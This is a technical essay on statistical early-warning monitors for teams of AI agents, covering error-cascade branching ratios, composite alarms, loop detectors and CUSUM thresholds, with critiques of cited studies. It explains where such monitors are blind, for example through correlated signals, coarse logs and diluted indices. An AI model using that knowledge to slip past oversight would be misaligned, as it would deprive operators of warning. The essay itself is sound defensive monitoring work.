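An R of 0.5 gives a mean of 2 errors, 0.9 gives 10, and 0.98 gives 50. At 1 or above the sum has no finite value, and a cascade can keep growing until it runs out of agents or something changes. This need not happen quickly. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, shows that a system can spend a while above 1 and come back. (A Hawkes process is a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events.)

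R does not necessarily give an earlier warning than an error count, because the count also rises with R. If original errors arrive at a rate μ and each error directly causes R more on average, the total error rate settles at μ/(1−R), so a rise in R from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the count by five. R is the better indicator when original errors are rare and the total still looks low, but then there are few errors to estimate it from.

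R belongs to the group and its connections, not to an agent. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models errors in teams of language models with a rate β at which an agent adopts a connected agent's error, a rate δ at which agents drop errors, and a matrix A of who is connected to whom. An error spreads at first if

$$\beta\,\lambda(A) > \delta$$

where λ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A. Since an error lasts 1/δ rounds on average, R is roughly βλ(A)/δ. Suppose β is 0.05 and δ is 0.3. Twelve agents that all read one another have λ = 11 and R ≈ 1.8, while the same twelve in a ring, each reading two neighbours, have λ = 2 and R ≈ 0.33. In the experiments, too, errors saturated highly connected teams quickly and accumulated more slowly in decentralised ones.

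#### Estimating R from logs

If the log links each error to the one it came from, estimating R is a matter of counting. The only adjustment is for recent errors, which have not yet had time to produce all their copies. Without such links, the size of the bursts still contains information. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, divide the record into equal windows, count the events in each, and use

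$$R \approx 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean count}}{\text{variance of the count}}}$$

When errors are independent, the variance of their count per window equals the mean, so R = 0. A mean of 4 and a variance of 16 give R = 0.5. The windows must be much longer than the delay between an error and its copies, or the estimate will be too low. In one test, Hardiman and Bouchaud used 4,500 windows, each twenty times as long as that delay.

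An incomplete log also lowers the usual estimate of R, which comes from regressing each step's activity on the step before. *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems* (2016), written with networks of neurons in mind, corrects this by using several lags. When the log covers only some units, the slope at lag k is bRᵏ, where b depends on how much is missing. If R is 0.9 and b is 0.5, the first two slopes are 0.45 and 0.405. Taking the first slope as R gives a mean cascade of about 1.8 errors, while dividing the second slope by the first gives the correct R of 0.9 and a mean cascade of 10. In simulated networks of 10,000 units, the method recovered R from the activity of ten units, or even one.

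#### Outside causes

The worst bias comes from shared outside causes. Suppose a database is down half the time, and the group makes on average 2 errors per window when the database is up and 18 when it is down. No error triggers another, so R is 0. But the mean count is 10 and the variance is 74, so Hardiman and Bouchaud's formula gives 0.63. Similarly, Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, obtained values close to 1 by fitting a Hawkes model to independent events whose rate changed from time to time. This was one of their reasons for rejecting a claim that financial markets permanently operate near R = 1.

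The remedy is to let the outside rate vary too. In data on Nikkei futures, *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) found that too smooth a rate still inflated R, and that the model had to allow changes within a few tens of minutes. Sornette's method tests whether copying or outside errors better explain the data. Copies follow their originals after a typical delay, while outside errors arrive regardless of what came before. In simulations with only an outside surge, the method wrongly reported a self-sustaining episode less than 1% of the time.

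His method also infers from timing alone which event probably triggered which, and this step loses about half of the statistical information. For an even chance of detecting that R is above 1, it needs about 2,000 triggering events if R is 1.05, but by the same formula only about 56 if R is 1.35. A monitor with a small log could therefore detect a fast-growing cascade but would probably miss a group whose R is only slightly above 1. All these estimators come from other fields, such as finance, neuroscience and epidemiology, so their accuracy on logs from AI agents is uncertain.

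### Watching and probing

All the measurements so far except the recovery test are passive, meaning the operator only watches. Passive observation is safe and takes few resources, but it can't easily separate a group's own dynamics from the effects of its circumstances. *Human Values Matter* (2026) simulates a society of language-model agents under different values and reports a lag-1 autocorrelation of population size of 0.985 in one condition and 0.958 in another. If these are treated as recovery rates, a disturbance takes about 46 steps to fade by half in the first society and 16 in the second. But the comparison doesn't use a deliberate disturbance, and slower changes in the agents' surroundings could produce the same difference.

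Active probing avoids this problem, because the operator compares disturbed and undisturbed copies in the same surroundings. If d₀ is the initial gap between them, and d_t is the gap after t rounds, the recovery rate is

$$k = \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{d_0}{d_t}$$

Recovery time can be measured for any quantity that the group should return to a normal level after a disturbance. In the theoretical model in *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026), that quantity is disagreement, and the time agents take to resolve a disagreement grows without limit as their coupling approaches a critical strength.

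This can take many copies. In the invoice group, changing one of the twelve answers shifts the share of approvals by 0.083. If the agents approve about half the invoices, independently of one another, that share has a standard deviation of 0.14 across copies. An operator then needs 96 altered copies and 96 unaltered ones to detect, at two standard errors, that half the original shift remains.

A planted error is easier to follow than a shifted average because the operator can choose a distinctive one, such as an invoice number that does not exist. Any agent that repeats it must have got it, directly or indirectly, from the plant, so outside causes hardly affect the resulting estimate of R. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) plants factual errors in the early outputs of chains of agents and records whether later agents keep, correct, transform or amplify them. *From Local Errors to System Failures*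 (2026) measures each agent's response to errors and combines the responses according to the structure of the system. Its experiments support predictions of which systems spread errors more strongly than others. Such predictions would help in choosing a design, but an alarm has to detect when a particular system's R has changed.

Copies of agents that can send emails or make payments must be probed in a sealed environment, where they may behave differently. An error planted in a live group has real consequences, and if the group is already close to a threshold, it could start the cascade that the probe was meant to measure.

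### A few decisive agents

An average over all agents can hide the agents where a problem starts. If one agent in twelve starts to produce bad information and the others have not yet adopted it, the average moves by only a twelfth of that agent's change.

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) traces extreme events to the agents responsible in three simulations run with five language models. In EconAgent, ten agents decide whether to work and how much to consume, and the event is unstable inflation. In TwinMarket, ten agents trade stock indices, and the event is extreme volatility. In SocialNetwork, twenty agents post and react to posts, and the event is polarised opinion.

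The method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. It first replaces every action in the run with a safe one, such as holding one's shares. It then restores the real actions one at a time in random order, re-simulating the run after each and measuring how much the risk changes. An action's score is its average effect over 1,000 random orders, and an agent's score is the sum of its actions' scores. As a check, Tang and colleagues replaced the ten highest-scoring actions in each TwinMarket run with safe ones. This cut the final risk by 51–78%, depending on the model, while replacing ten random actions changed it by less than 9%.

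Tang and colleagues measure concentration with the Gini coefficient of the agents' scores, which is 0 if all agents contribute equally and approaches 1 if a single agent in a large group contributes everything. The averages run from 0.33 to 0.61, and all five for SocialNetwork are below 0.4. These values aren't enough to support their conclusion that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. With ten agents, a Gini coefficient of 0.5 can mean that one agent accounts for 60% of the total and the rest share the remainder equally, or that five agents account for 20% each. The calculation also ignores the sign of each score, so an agent that strongly dampened the event counts as much as one that drove it.

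They also report that agents tend to raise or lower risk together, which they measure on a scale from 0 (the agents' contributions cancel out) to 1 (all contributions go in the same direction). The averages in TwinMarket are between 0.25 and 0.35. Ten equally influential agents acting in random directions would score about 0.25, so these averages are weak evidence that TwinMarket's agents move together.

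The method can also understate an agent's role in herding. When it restores an agent's action, it replays what the agent did in the original run, even if the message or price that prompted the action is now missing. An agent whose sale persuaded nine others to sell therefore gets blamed only for its own sale.

The method can explain events only after they happen, because it requires the outcome of the run. Tang and colleagues analysed only runs in which an extreme event occurred, five for each combination of model and simulation. Runs without an extreme event might show the same concentration. In EconAgent, most of the risk had often accumulated long before the event, which suggests that there was time for a warning, but they could identify when it had accumulated only by working backwards from the event.

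MacLaren and colleagues show how choosing the right agents to monitor could help give advance warning of a transition. They simulated networks of around 100 nodes, each of which can tip from a low state to a high one. Warning signals generally rose more consistently when computed from five nodes with strong input from their neighbours than from all nodes, while five random nodes were of little use. The best five change as the transition proceeds, and when nodes tip from high to low, the nodes with the weakest input are the best to monitor. If the network is unknown, picking the nodes that fluctuate most works about as well, but the choice gets much worse when it is based on only ten samples.

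### What the logs leave out

Many of these measures require a record of who addressed whom, which logs often lack. AGNTCY's *Observability and Evaluation*, a guide to monitoring connected agents, describes the difficulty of seeing how they share information and recommends recording every action with its outcome. Li and colleagues' event records contain the run, the time, the type of event, the agent's role and the content, but no separate field for the recipient. An analyst can usually work out the recipient in a team of three with one orchestrator. Posts on a shared message board have no addressee, so the analyst would need a record of who read each post to know who could have copied it. Seol, whose self-published framework applies the branching ratio to AI agents, thinks the ratio can be estimated directly only in systems with internal event logs.

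Coarse timestamps and slow servers can also distort measurements. If software saves events once a minute and agents answer within seconds, an error and its copies get the same timestamp, and an analyst can't tell whether the agents copied one another or all made the error for the same reason. Hardiman and Bouchaud describe a fit to market data that mostly captured how the exchange had bundled its messages within a millisecond. A slow server lengthens every delay, so recovery seems slower by the clock even though it takes the same number of rounds.

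An update to the model behind the agents can suddenly change their wording, choice of tools and message length, which shifts the baselines of most measures. An estimate over a 500-round window then mixes old and new behaviour for 500 rounds after each update. Even a new embedding model changes all the novelty scores, although the agents' behaviour stays the same. An operator can reduce these problems by logging version numbers and running a fixed set of tasks before and after each change.

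Semantic checks require additional compute. Having a language model judge each of the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged, at 1,000 tokens apiece, would take 70 million tokens. Li and colleagues use such a judge only after runs have finished, on samples of 10 and 30, and suggest sending it only the ambiguous cases. But if the judge receives only cases flagged by simpler checks, it can't catch problems those checks miss, such as a loop in which the wording keeps changing, so it should also receive a small random sample of the rest.

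## Combining several signals into one alarm

Repeated cycles and falling novelty have different harmless causes. A writer and a reviewer may pass a draft back and forth many times, but each revision adds something new. Agents confirming an answer repeat what has already been said, usually for only a message or two. An alarm that requires both signals would not go off in either case, but would still detect two agents that keep thanking each other. The benefit of combining signals depends on the rule used to combine them and on whether their errors are independent.

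### Counting votes

Suppose an operator watches five signals. Each goes off in 5% of healthy time windows and in 60% of the windows before a failure, independently of the others. The chance that at least k of the n signals go off in a window is then

$$P(\text{at least }k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}$$

where p is 0.05 in healthy windows and 0.60 before a failure. For the last column of the table, suppose that five signals in the invoice group cross their thresholds in rounds 16, 17, 19, 21 and 24 and stay above them, and that the onset is again round 20.

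| Signals required | False alarms per healthy window | Hits per window before a failure | Lead time in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 22.6% | 99% | +4 |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 91% | +3 |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 68% | +1 |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 34% | −1 |
| All five | 0.00003% | 8% | −4 |

An "any" rule raises the alarm when the first signal fires, while an "all" rule waits until every signal has fired. Requiring two of five signals produces fewer false alarms than relying on a single signal (2.3% instead of 5%) and more hits (91% instead of 60%).

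The table can't be used to pick the best rule, because the false-alarm rates are so different. To bring the false-alarm rate of "any" down to 5%, the operator has to raise every threshold until each signal goes off in only 1% of healthy windows, which also reduces hits. The next table compares the rules at a 5% false-alarm rate, on the assumption that each signal's score follows a normal distribution that shifts upwards before a failure without getting wider.

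| Rule, at 5% false alarms | Hits if all five signals respond | Hits if only one responds |
|---|---|---|
| One responding signal, alone | 60% | 60% |
| Any of five | 87% | 36% |
| Three of five | 97% | 14% |
| Sum of the five scores | 99.5% | 21% |

The right-hand column shows why watching every signal can hurt. If agents fail by looping and only the cycle count reacts, the other four signals add only noise, and every combination does worse than the cycle count alone. "Any" comes closest to matching it, so it suits an operator who expects different failures to appear in different signals.

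Both tables assume the signals are independent, which is rare in practice. Suppose a slow server sets off all five signals in one healthy window out of fifty, while each signal still goes off in 5% of healthy windows overall. With the original thresholds, the "three of five" rule gives a false alarm in 2.0% of healthy windows instead of 0.12%, about seventeen times as often. The "any" rule's false alarm rate falls from 22.6% to 16.1% because the false alarms overlap. If all five signals were copies of the same one, every rule would have a 5% false alarm rate and a 60% detection rate.

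Variance and autocorrelation are mathematically related because both depend on the recovery rate k. *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators* (2026) derives a general link between the stability estimates they give. A rise in both is therefore much weaker confirmation than a rise in two unrelated signals. Requiring both to rise still rules out false alarms caused by larger shocks, which raise only the variance. Missing values and outliers can also make the two estimates disagree, so a disagreement may only reflect problems in the log.

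### Signals of a currency crisis

Economists had a working system of this kind in the 1990s. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998), Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart monitored several economic indicators, each with its own threshold. When an indicator crossed its threshold, they treated it as a signal that a currency crisis might follow within 24 months. The best indicators included exports, the deviation of the real exchange rate from its trend, and the ratio of broad money to foreign reserves. They set the thresholds to balance the risk of false signals against the risk of missed crises.

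The approach ranks its indicators by their noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{noise-to-signal} = \frac{\text{share of calm months with a signal}}{\text{share of pre-crisis months with a signal}}$$

An indicator that goes off at random has a ratio of 1, and a lower ratio is better. Each signal in the voting example has a ratio of 0.05/0.60, or about 0.083. Kaminsky later combined the indicators by adding up their signals, weighting each by one divided by its ratio so that more reliable indicators count for more.

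A rule can have a low ratio and still miss most failures, because false alarms can fall faster than hits as the rule gets stricter. In the voting example, "all five" has by far the lowest ratio, about 0.000004, but it misses 92% of the windows before a failure. The ratio also doesn't measure how early a signal comes, since a signal one month before a crisis counts the same as one 24 months before. The weights can count one cause twice because they treat each indicator as separate evidence. For example, an overvalued currency also hurts exports, so both indicators may signal the same problem.

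Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* extended the system and tested it on new cases, the crises of 1997 and 1998. The system anticipated some of them fairly well but had several weaknesses. This is a modest record for a system with decades of data behind its indicators, and no group of AI agents has a comparable history.

### Adding up scores

A vote discards how far each signal has moved. A sum keeps this information, but the signals first need a common scale. The usual method, which the ecologists Drake and Griffen proposed in 2010, subtracts each signal's average so far and divides by its standard deviation so far:

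$$z_i(t)=\frac{w_i(t)-\bar w_i(1{:}t)}{s_i(1{:}t)},\qquad C(t)=\sum_i \pm z_i(t)$$

The minus sign is for signals that should fall before a failure, such as novelty. The alarm goes off when C exceeds its running average by one or two standard deviations.

Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, tried the method on *Didinium nasutum*, a single-celled predator, kept in small tubes. They fed some populations 300 prey a day throughout and cut the supply to zero over 10, 15 or 20 days for the others. Every day they counted the predators in a sample and measured their width. From the counts they calculated five statistical indicators, including autocorrelation and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), and they added average body size and its spread. They tested all 127 combinations of these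 seven indicators. The onset of collapse was defined as the point when the population's growth rate fell below replacement and stayed there.

With the alarm threshold at 1σ, warnings came up to 16 days before the onset, but more than half of the healthy populations also triggered false alarms. At 2σ, false alarms fell to about 10% of healthy populations, and the composites detected up to 65% of the collapses, with warnings up to 11 days ahead. The five extra days of lead time at 1σ came from a threshold that was too low to be useful.

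The most robust combination was the coefficient of variation with both measures of body size. Hungry predators shrink before they die out, so body size adds information that population counts do not contain. But three of the five statistical indicators measure autocorrelation in slightly different ways, so a sum that includes all three mostly repeats the same information. Combining indicators did not always help. The return rate alone was the most reliable metric at 1σ when food declined at the medium rate.

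These percentages come from only 16 collapsing populations and 10 healthy ones. A false-alarm rate of 10% therefore means a false alarm in one healthy population, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Clements and Ozgul call the result preliminary. They picked the best of 127 combinations using the same populations on which they report its performance, which makes it look better than it would on new ones.

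An alarm can also require the composite to stay high for a while, which is the simplest way to accumulate evidence over time. Clements, McCarthy and Blanchard (2019), in *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems*, simulated North Sea cod after fishing pressure falls, looking for signs of recovery rather than collapse. When fishing was reduced most slowly, a sum of autocorrelation and the spread of body sizes gave a signal before 86% of recoveries and in 13% of simulations without a recovery. Requiring a signal in two consecutive years changed these figures to 83% and 7%, and the earliest warning came 45 years ahead instead of 46. A team of agents that fails within ten rounds would lose relatively more of its warning time by waiting one extra round.

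*Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves* (O'Brien and Clements, 2021) applied the same two-step rule to daily case counts from 24 countries. The composite of variance, autocorrelation and skewness missed 28% of waves, while variance alone missed 37%, skewness 43% and autocorrelation 53%. This doesn't prove that the composite is better, since a rule that goes off more often also misses fewer waves. On average, the composite was about two weeks early for the first and second waves and five days late for the third. O'Brien and Clements think that the calm period before the third wave was too short, which would also be a problem for agents that start a new task before the last disturbance has settled.

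### The order in which signals appear

If stress affects individuals before it affects the group, an operator could watch for a sequence of signals. In *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025) looked for such a sequence in *Paramecium caudatum*, another single-celled organism. A camera on a robotic arm filmed each population every three hours. Ten populations received a little more copper every day for ten days, ten received predatory flatworms all at once, and ten were controls.

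| Change in the copper-treated populations | Hours after the first dose |
|---|---|
| Swimming speed falls | 73 |
| Body length falls | 91 |
| Coefficient of variation of abundance rises | about 95 |
| Abundance falls | 111 |
| Collapse (below 10% of the earlier abundance) | about 121 |

Swimming speed changed about one generation, or 22 hours, before the statistical signal. Body length's lead is much less certain, because it was only about four hours and the uncertainty interval for the change in length runs from 88 to 103 hours. A different statistical method put the changes in speed and length only eight hours apart, with overlapping intervals, but both still came well before the fall in abundance.

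There was no such sequence with flatworms. Abundance began to fall immediately, and neither speed nor length showed a clear trend, so an alarm that required behaviour to change first would have missed these collapses. The copper result compares the average of ten treated populations with the average of nine controls (a tenth control collapsed for unknown reasons and was excluded). It does not establish that someone observing a single population could have set a threshold on swimming speed that kept false alarms low.

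For AI agents, the equivalent of swimming speed is a measure of individual behaviour, such as how often an agent copies a reason or repeats a tool call. The experiment is a good reason to include such measures alongside group statistics, but it does not show that they change first in software.

### Trained weights and pooled data

A plain sum gives every signal the same weight. A trained classifier learns the weights from past runs that someone has labelled as failed or healthy. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, fits

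$$\ln\frac{P(\text{failure})}{1-P(\text{failure})} = b_0+\sum_i b_i z_i$$

The advantage is greatest when signals are correlated. Suppose signal A rises by two standard deviations before a failure and signal B by one, and their correlation is 0.8 in both healthy and failing windows. At a 5% false alarm rate, A alone catches 64% of the failing windows. The sum A + B catches 47%, while the best weighting, 2A − B, catches 72%. B gets a negative weight even though it rises before failures, because it is more useful as a measure of the noise it shares with A.

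Legault, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Application of early warning signs to physiological contexts*, compared 15 multivariate indicators in 763 patients on long-term dialysis, using eleven blood measures taken roughly every two weeks. When one model included all 15 indicators, three of them changed sign from their individual results, so that high values were associated with a lower risk of death. Legault and colleagues suggest that these indicators may pick up protective mechanisms in the body, but shared noise is a simpler possible explanation.

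| Predictors of death | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, diabetes and length of follow-up | 0.74 |
| The same, plus the best single indicator | 0.796 |
| The same, plus the best two | 0.798 |
| The same, plus three | 0.81 |
| The same, plus 13 | 0.825 |

The best two indicators both measure variance and overlap so much that the second adds almost nothing. The larger gain came from indicators that did only moderately well alone but added different information. That gain was just 0.03 for twelve more indicators, and some of it may not carry over to new patients, because extra predictors tend to improve a model's fit to its training data. The best indicators began to rise about three months before death.

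Weighting all signals equally is cruder than training the weights on past failures, but it requires no failure data. An operator who trained weights for twelve signals on twenty recorded collapses would mostly be fitting noise, and an update to the model behind the agents could make those weights obsolete.

The choice of signals may matter more than their weights. *Evaluating the performance of multivariate indicators of resilience loss* (Weinans, Quax and colleagues, 2021) compared 13 indicators on simulated networks of plants and pollinators and found that none was best in every case. When samples were far apart in time, indicators based on variance did better than those based on autocorrelation. When random shocks grew with the size of the populations, nearly all the variance indicators failed, while the autocorrelation indicators kept working in the small network. An operator who doesn't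 know which problem affects the logs could therefore reasonably include one indicator of each type. All 13 did worse when only part of a large network collapsed.

Another approach pools the raw data before calculating anything. Laitinen and Lahti (2022), in *Probabilistic Multivariate Early Warning Signals*, fit one model to all the series at once:

$$X_{t+1} = \phi_t X_t + \epsilon_t$$

Here X is the list of all measured quantities, and φ is their shared autocorrelation, which can change gradually over time. The method estimates the probability that φ has been rising and counts a warning when that probability is above 90%. In simulations of plants and pollinators, it was more sensitive than the alternatives.

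Pooling data across agents helps when runs are short. In the earlier example with 20 measurements, pooling twelve agents that fluctuate independently and share the same φ reduces the standard error from 0.21 to 0.06. The gain shrinks when the agents are correlated, as they are when they start to herd. Estimating a single φ for all agents also averages away a problem that begins in one of them. The simulations tested whole records up to the moment of collapse, so the method's sensitivity there does not show how early the alarm would have gone off.

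### The Agent Stability Index

Composites designed for AI agents have much less evidence behind them. Rath's January 2026 framework for drift includes an Agent Stability Index with twelve components in four groups.

| Group | Weight | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs, stability of reasoning steps, calibration of confidence |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice, order and parameters of tool calls |
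| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement among agents, messages per handoff, adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Output length, new types of error, human interventions |

Each component runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect stability, and the three components in each group share its weight equally. The first 20 interactions of a workflow provide the baseline. The index then covers windows of 50 interactions, and the alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

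With these weights, the index reacts only weakly to a problem in one place. If messages per handoff went completely out of control and everything else stayed perfect, the index would fall only from 1 to 0.92. Even if all three behavioural boundaries dropped to zero, so that agents kept making new kinds of error and humans had to intervene constantly, the index would be 0.80 and would not trigger an alarm. Sums had the same weakness in the voting example, where only one signal responded and the others diluted it.

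Rath's median workflow is too short for the three-window rule unless the windows overlap. It lasts 127 interactions, or 107 after the baseline, which is enough for only two separate windows of 50. If the windows overlap and each starts one interaction after the last, neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 interactions, so waiting for three of them would do little to prevent false alarms.

Rath simulated all 847 workflows, including the behaviour of the language models, although one passage in the paper describes data from financial services. In the simulation, task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in those with a low index. These figures are not evidence about deployed agents, because the simulation determines how drift affects performance.

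One component of the index, the rate of human intervention, is also an outcome. Rath calls it the ultimate indicator of drift and reports that systems with a low index need about three times as many interventions. But we should expect an index that includes interventions to correlate with them. Testing whether the index gives a warning would require removing this component, and probably confidence calibration too, because measuring calibration requires knowing which answers were right.

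The simulation also doesn't show whether twelve components are better than a few. Over 500 interactions, the group that Rath describes as declining fastest lost 46% and the most resilient lost 45%, so one group would have tracked the overall decline almost as well as all four. Rath does not report how often a healthy workflow would fall below the 0.75 threshold and trigger a false alarm.

### A cascade for loops

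In a cascade, a check that needs little computation runs first, and a second check must confirm its result. *When Agents Do Not Stop* applies this logic to program code. A loop without an effective limit counts as a failure only if it involves agents and each pass makes resource-intensive calls or adds to stored data. This excludes harmless cycles, such as a program that fetches successive pages of results.

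In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) tested a cascade on logs from working agents. The IBM Research team built an application in which a supervisor directed a search agent and a stock agent to answer questions about the stock market. They ran 525 questions with each of three versions of the agents' instructions, for a total of 1,575 runs. They labelled 57 runs (a base rate of 3.6%) as bad cycles, meaning that the agents hit the limit on repeated steps or kept regenerating information they already had.

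They compared three single checks with the cascade:

- The graph check counts how often one step leads to another and flags unusually frequent links.
- The call-stack check lists the steps in order of time and flags sequences that recur unusually often.
- The meaning check compares the embeddings of outputs that come from the same parent step, and flags a run if any two are nearly the same.
- The cascade applies the call-stack check first and then uses the meaning check to confirm what it finds.

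Precision (P) in the next table is the share of flagged runs that were bad cycles. Recall (R) is the share of bad cycles that were flagged. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R).

| Method | Bad cycles found, of 57 | Healthy runs flagged, of 1,518 | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 25 | 525 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Meaning | 52 | 267 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Call stack | 50 | 114 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Cascade | 49 | about 30 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

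The cascade's 0.72 is a large improvement on the call stack's 0.45, which is the fair comparison. The abstract instead compares it with 0.08 for structural analysis, which is the graph check and isn't part of the cascade. The cascade missed one more bad cycle than the call stack alone but cut false alarms from 7.5% of healthy runs to about 2%. It also saved computation, because it ran the compute-intensive comparison of meanings only on the runs that the call-stack check had flagged, about one in ten.

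Combining the checks worked because they made different mistakes. The call-stack check flagged agents that repeated a sequence of steps for a good reason. The meaning check often flagged agents that had fetched share prices for two companies, since long lists of prices have similar embeddings even when the numbers differ. If the errors had been fully independent, about 1.3% of healthy runs would have failed both checks. The actual figure of about 2% is fairly close, and the cascade's slightly looser similarity threshold explains at least some of the gap.

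George and colleagues chose the best thresholds using the same 1,575 runs on which they report the scores, and all the runs come from one application, so performance elsewhere could well be lower. The cascade's second check, which compares meanings, also can't recover bad cycles missed by the first check, which uses the call stack. The first check missed seven.

All of these figures come from finished runs, which the cascade classified afterwards. George and colleagues list real-time detection as future work. In a live system, the cascade could not raise an alarm until both of its checks had triggered, and each check needs some repetition to detect a loop. It might still stop a loop long before the step limit does, but nobody has yet measured how many repetitions it would need.

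## False alarms, lead time and the alarm threshold

When failures are rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor is fairly accurate. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 time windows, 10 of which precede a failure. The alarm goes off in 80% of those 10 and in 5% of the other 990. That makes 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only one alarm in seven is right. With a base rate π, a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F,

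$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}$$

Catching all 10 windows instead of 8 would raise the share of alarms that are right only from 14% to 17%. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.8%. The base rate affects this share just as much. George and colleagues' loop-detecting cascade was right in 62% of its alarms when 3.6% of runs contained a bad cycle. If only 1% of runs did, about 30% of its alarms would be right.

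False-alarm rates per round and per run differ as much in real data as they do in the invoice group. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studies how quickly software detects that a single language model has begun to make things up, in texts that average about 120 tokens. To keep false alarms to 1% of healthy texts, the software can have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.01% per token. The unit used to count hits matters too. If all 10 windows in the example precede the same failure, missing two of them may not matter, but if each precedes a different failure, the operator misses two failures.

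### The cumulative-sum detector

A detector can lower its false-alarm rate without missing small changes by accumulating evidence over several windows. The standard method is the cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial inspection. To look for a rise of δ standard deviations, it works as follows:

1. Express the new value as z, the number of standard deviations above the healthy average.
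2. Add δz − δ²/2 to the running score.
3. If the score is now negative, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm if the score has reached the threshold h.

In one line,

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \delta z_t - \tfrac{\delta^2}{2}\right)$$

The amount added to the score is the logarithm of the new value's probability under the shifted distribution divided by its probability under the healthy one. This amount averages −δ²/2 in a healthy system, so the score keeps falling back to zero, and +δ²/2 after the shift, so the score climbs. The table shows a detector with δ = 1 and a threshold of 4, in a system that shifts in window 5.

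| Window | z | z − 0.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.1 |

The alarm goes off in window 8, although no single value is unusual. The reset in windows 1, 2 and 4 keeps a long healthy period from building up a large negative score that a real change would first have to cancel.

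JMP, a maker of statistical software, compares a two-sided CUSUM, which accumulates deviations over time, with a chart that tests each value separately. The CUSUM raises a false alarm every 465 samples on average, and the chart every 370. The CUSUM detects a shift of half a standard deviation in 38 samples, while the chart takes 155. The chart is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, taking 2.0 samples against the CUSUM's 2.6, so accumulating deviations doesn't speed up detection of a sudden collapse.

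The threshold determines both errors. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) sets out the standard argument. In a healthy system, the chance that a climb from zero reaches h before the score falls back is at most e⁻ʰ. Every attempt takes at least one window, so the mean time between false alarms, γ, is at least eʰ, and a threshold of h = ln γ is high enough. After a change, the score gains D per window on average and needs about h/D windows to reach the threshold. Therefore

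$$\text{detection delay} \approx \frac{\ln\gamma}{D}, \qquad D = \frac{\delta^2}{2}$$

D is the information gained per window. It is proportional to the square of the shift, so halving the shift makes the delay four times as long. The rule assumes that values are independent across windows and normally distributed, that the operator knows the healthy average and the size of the shift, and that the shift is sudden and permanent. Under ideal conditions, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given mean time between false alarms, according to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023).

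### An earlier change with a later alarm

This rule lets an operator compare a precursor with an outcome metric at the same false-alarm budget. In an example with a budget of one false alarm per 1,000 windows, ln γ is 6.9. The outcome metric shifts by one standard deviation at onset (time 0). The precursor shifts ten windows earlier, but only by half a standard deviation.

| Signal | Changes at | D | Delay | Alarm at |
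|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome metric | 0 | 0.5 | 14 | +14 |
| One precursor | −10 | 0.125 | 55 | +45 |
| Four independent precursors | −10 | 0.5 | 14 | +4 |
| Four precursors, pairwise correlation 0.5 | −10 | 0.2 | 35 | +25 |

The single precursor changes ten windows before the outcome metric but raises its alarm 31 windows after the outcome metric's alarm. It would have to change 41 windows before the outcome metric for the two alarms to occur at the same time. An earlier change therefore does not necessarily lead to an earlier alarm, and a plot showing one curve rising before another is not enough to decide which metric an operator should watch.

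Four independent precursors together raise the alarm sooner than the outcome metric, because their information adds up. *A Quantum Speedup in Localizing Transmission Loss Change in Optical Networks* (2025) has the same sum in its formula for the delay when several probes cross a failing link. But the alarm at +4 still comes after the onset, so it detects the instability faster without giving a warning. A warning would require six such precursors, which together raise the alarm about one window before the onset.

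Correlation removes most of this gain. For m precursors with the same shift and pairwise correlation c,

$$D = \frac{\delta^2}{2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)c}$$

With c = 0.5, the fraction on the right cannot exceed 2, no matter how many precursors the operator adds, so the alarm comes no earlier than about +18.

The false-alarm budget also affects the signals unequally. Allowing one false alarm per 100 windows instead of one per 1,000 moves the outcome metric's alarm from +14 to +9, the single precursor's from +45 to +27, and that of the four independent precursors from +4 to −1. The four precursors therefore give advance warning only at the looser budget.

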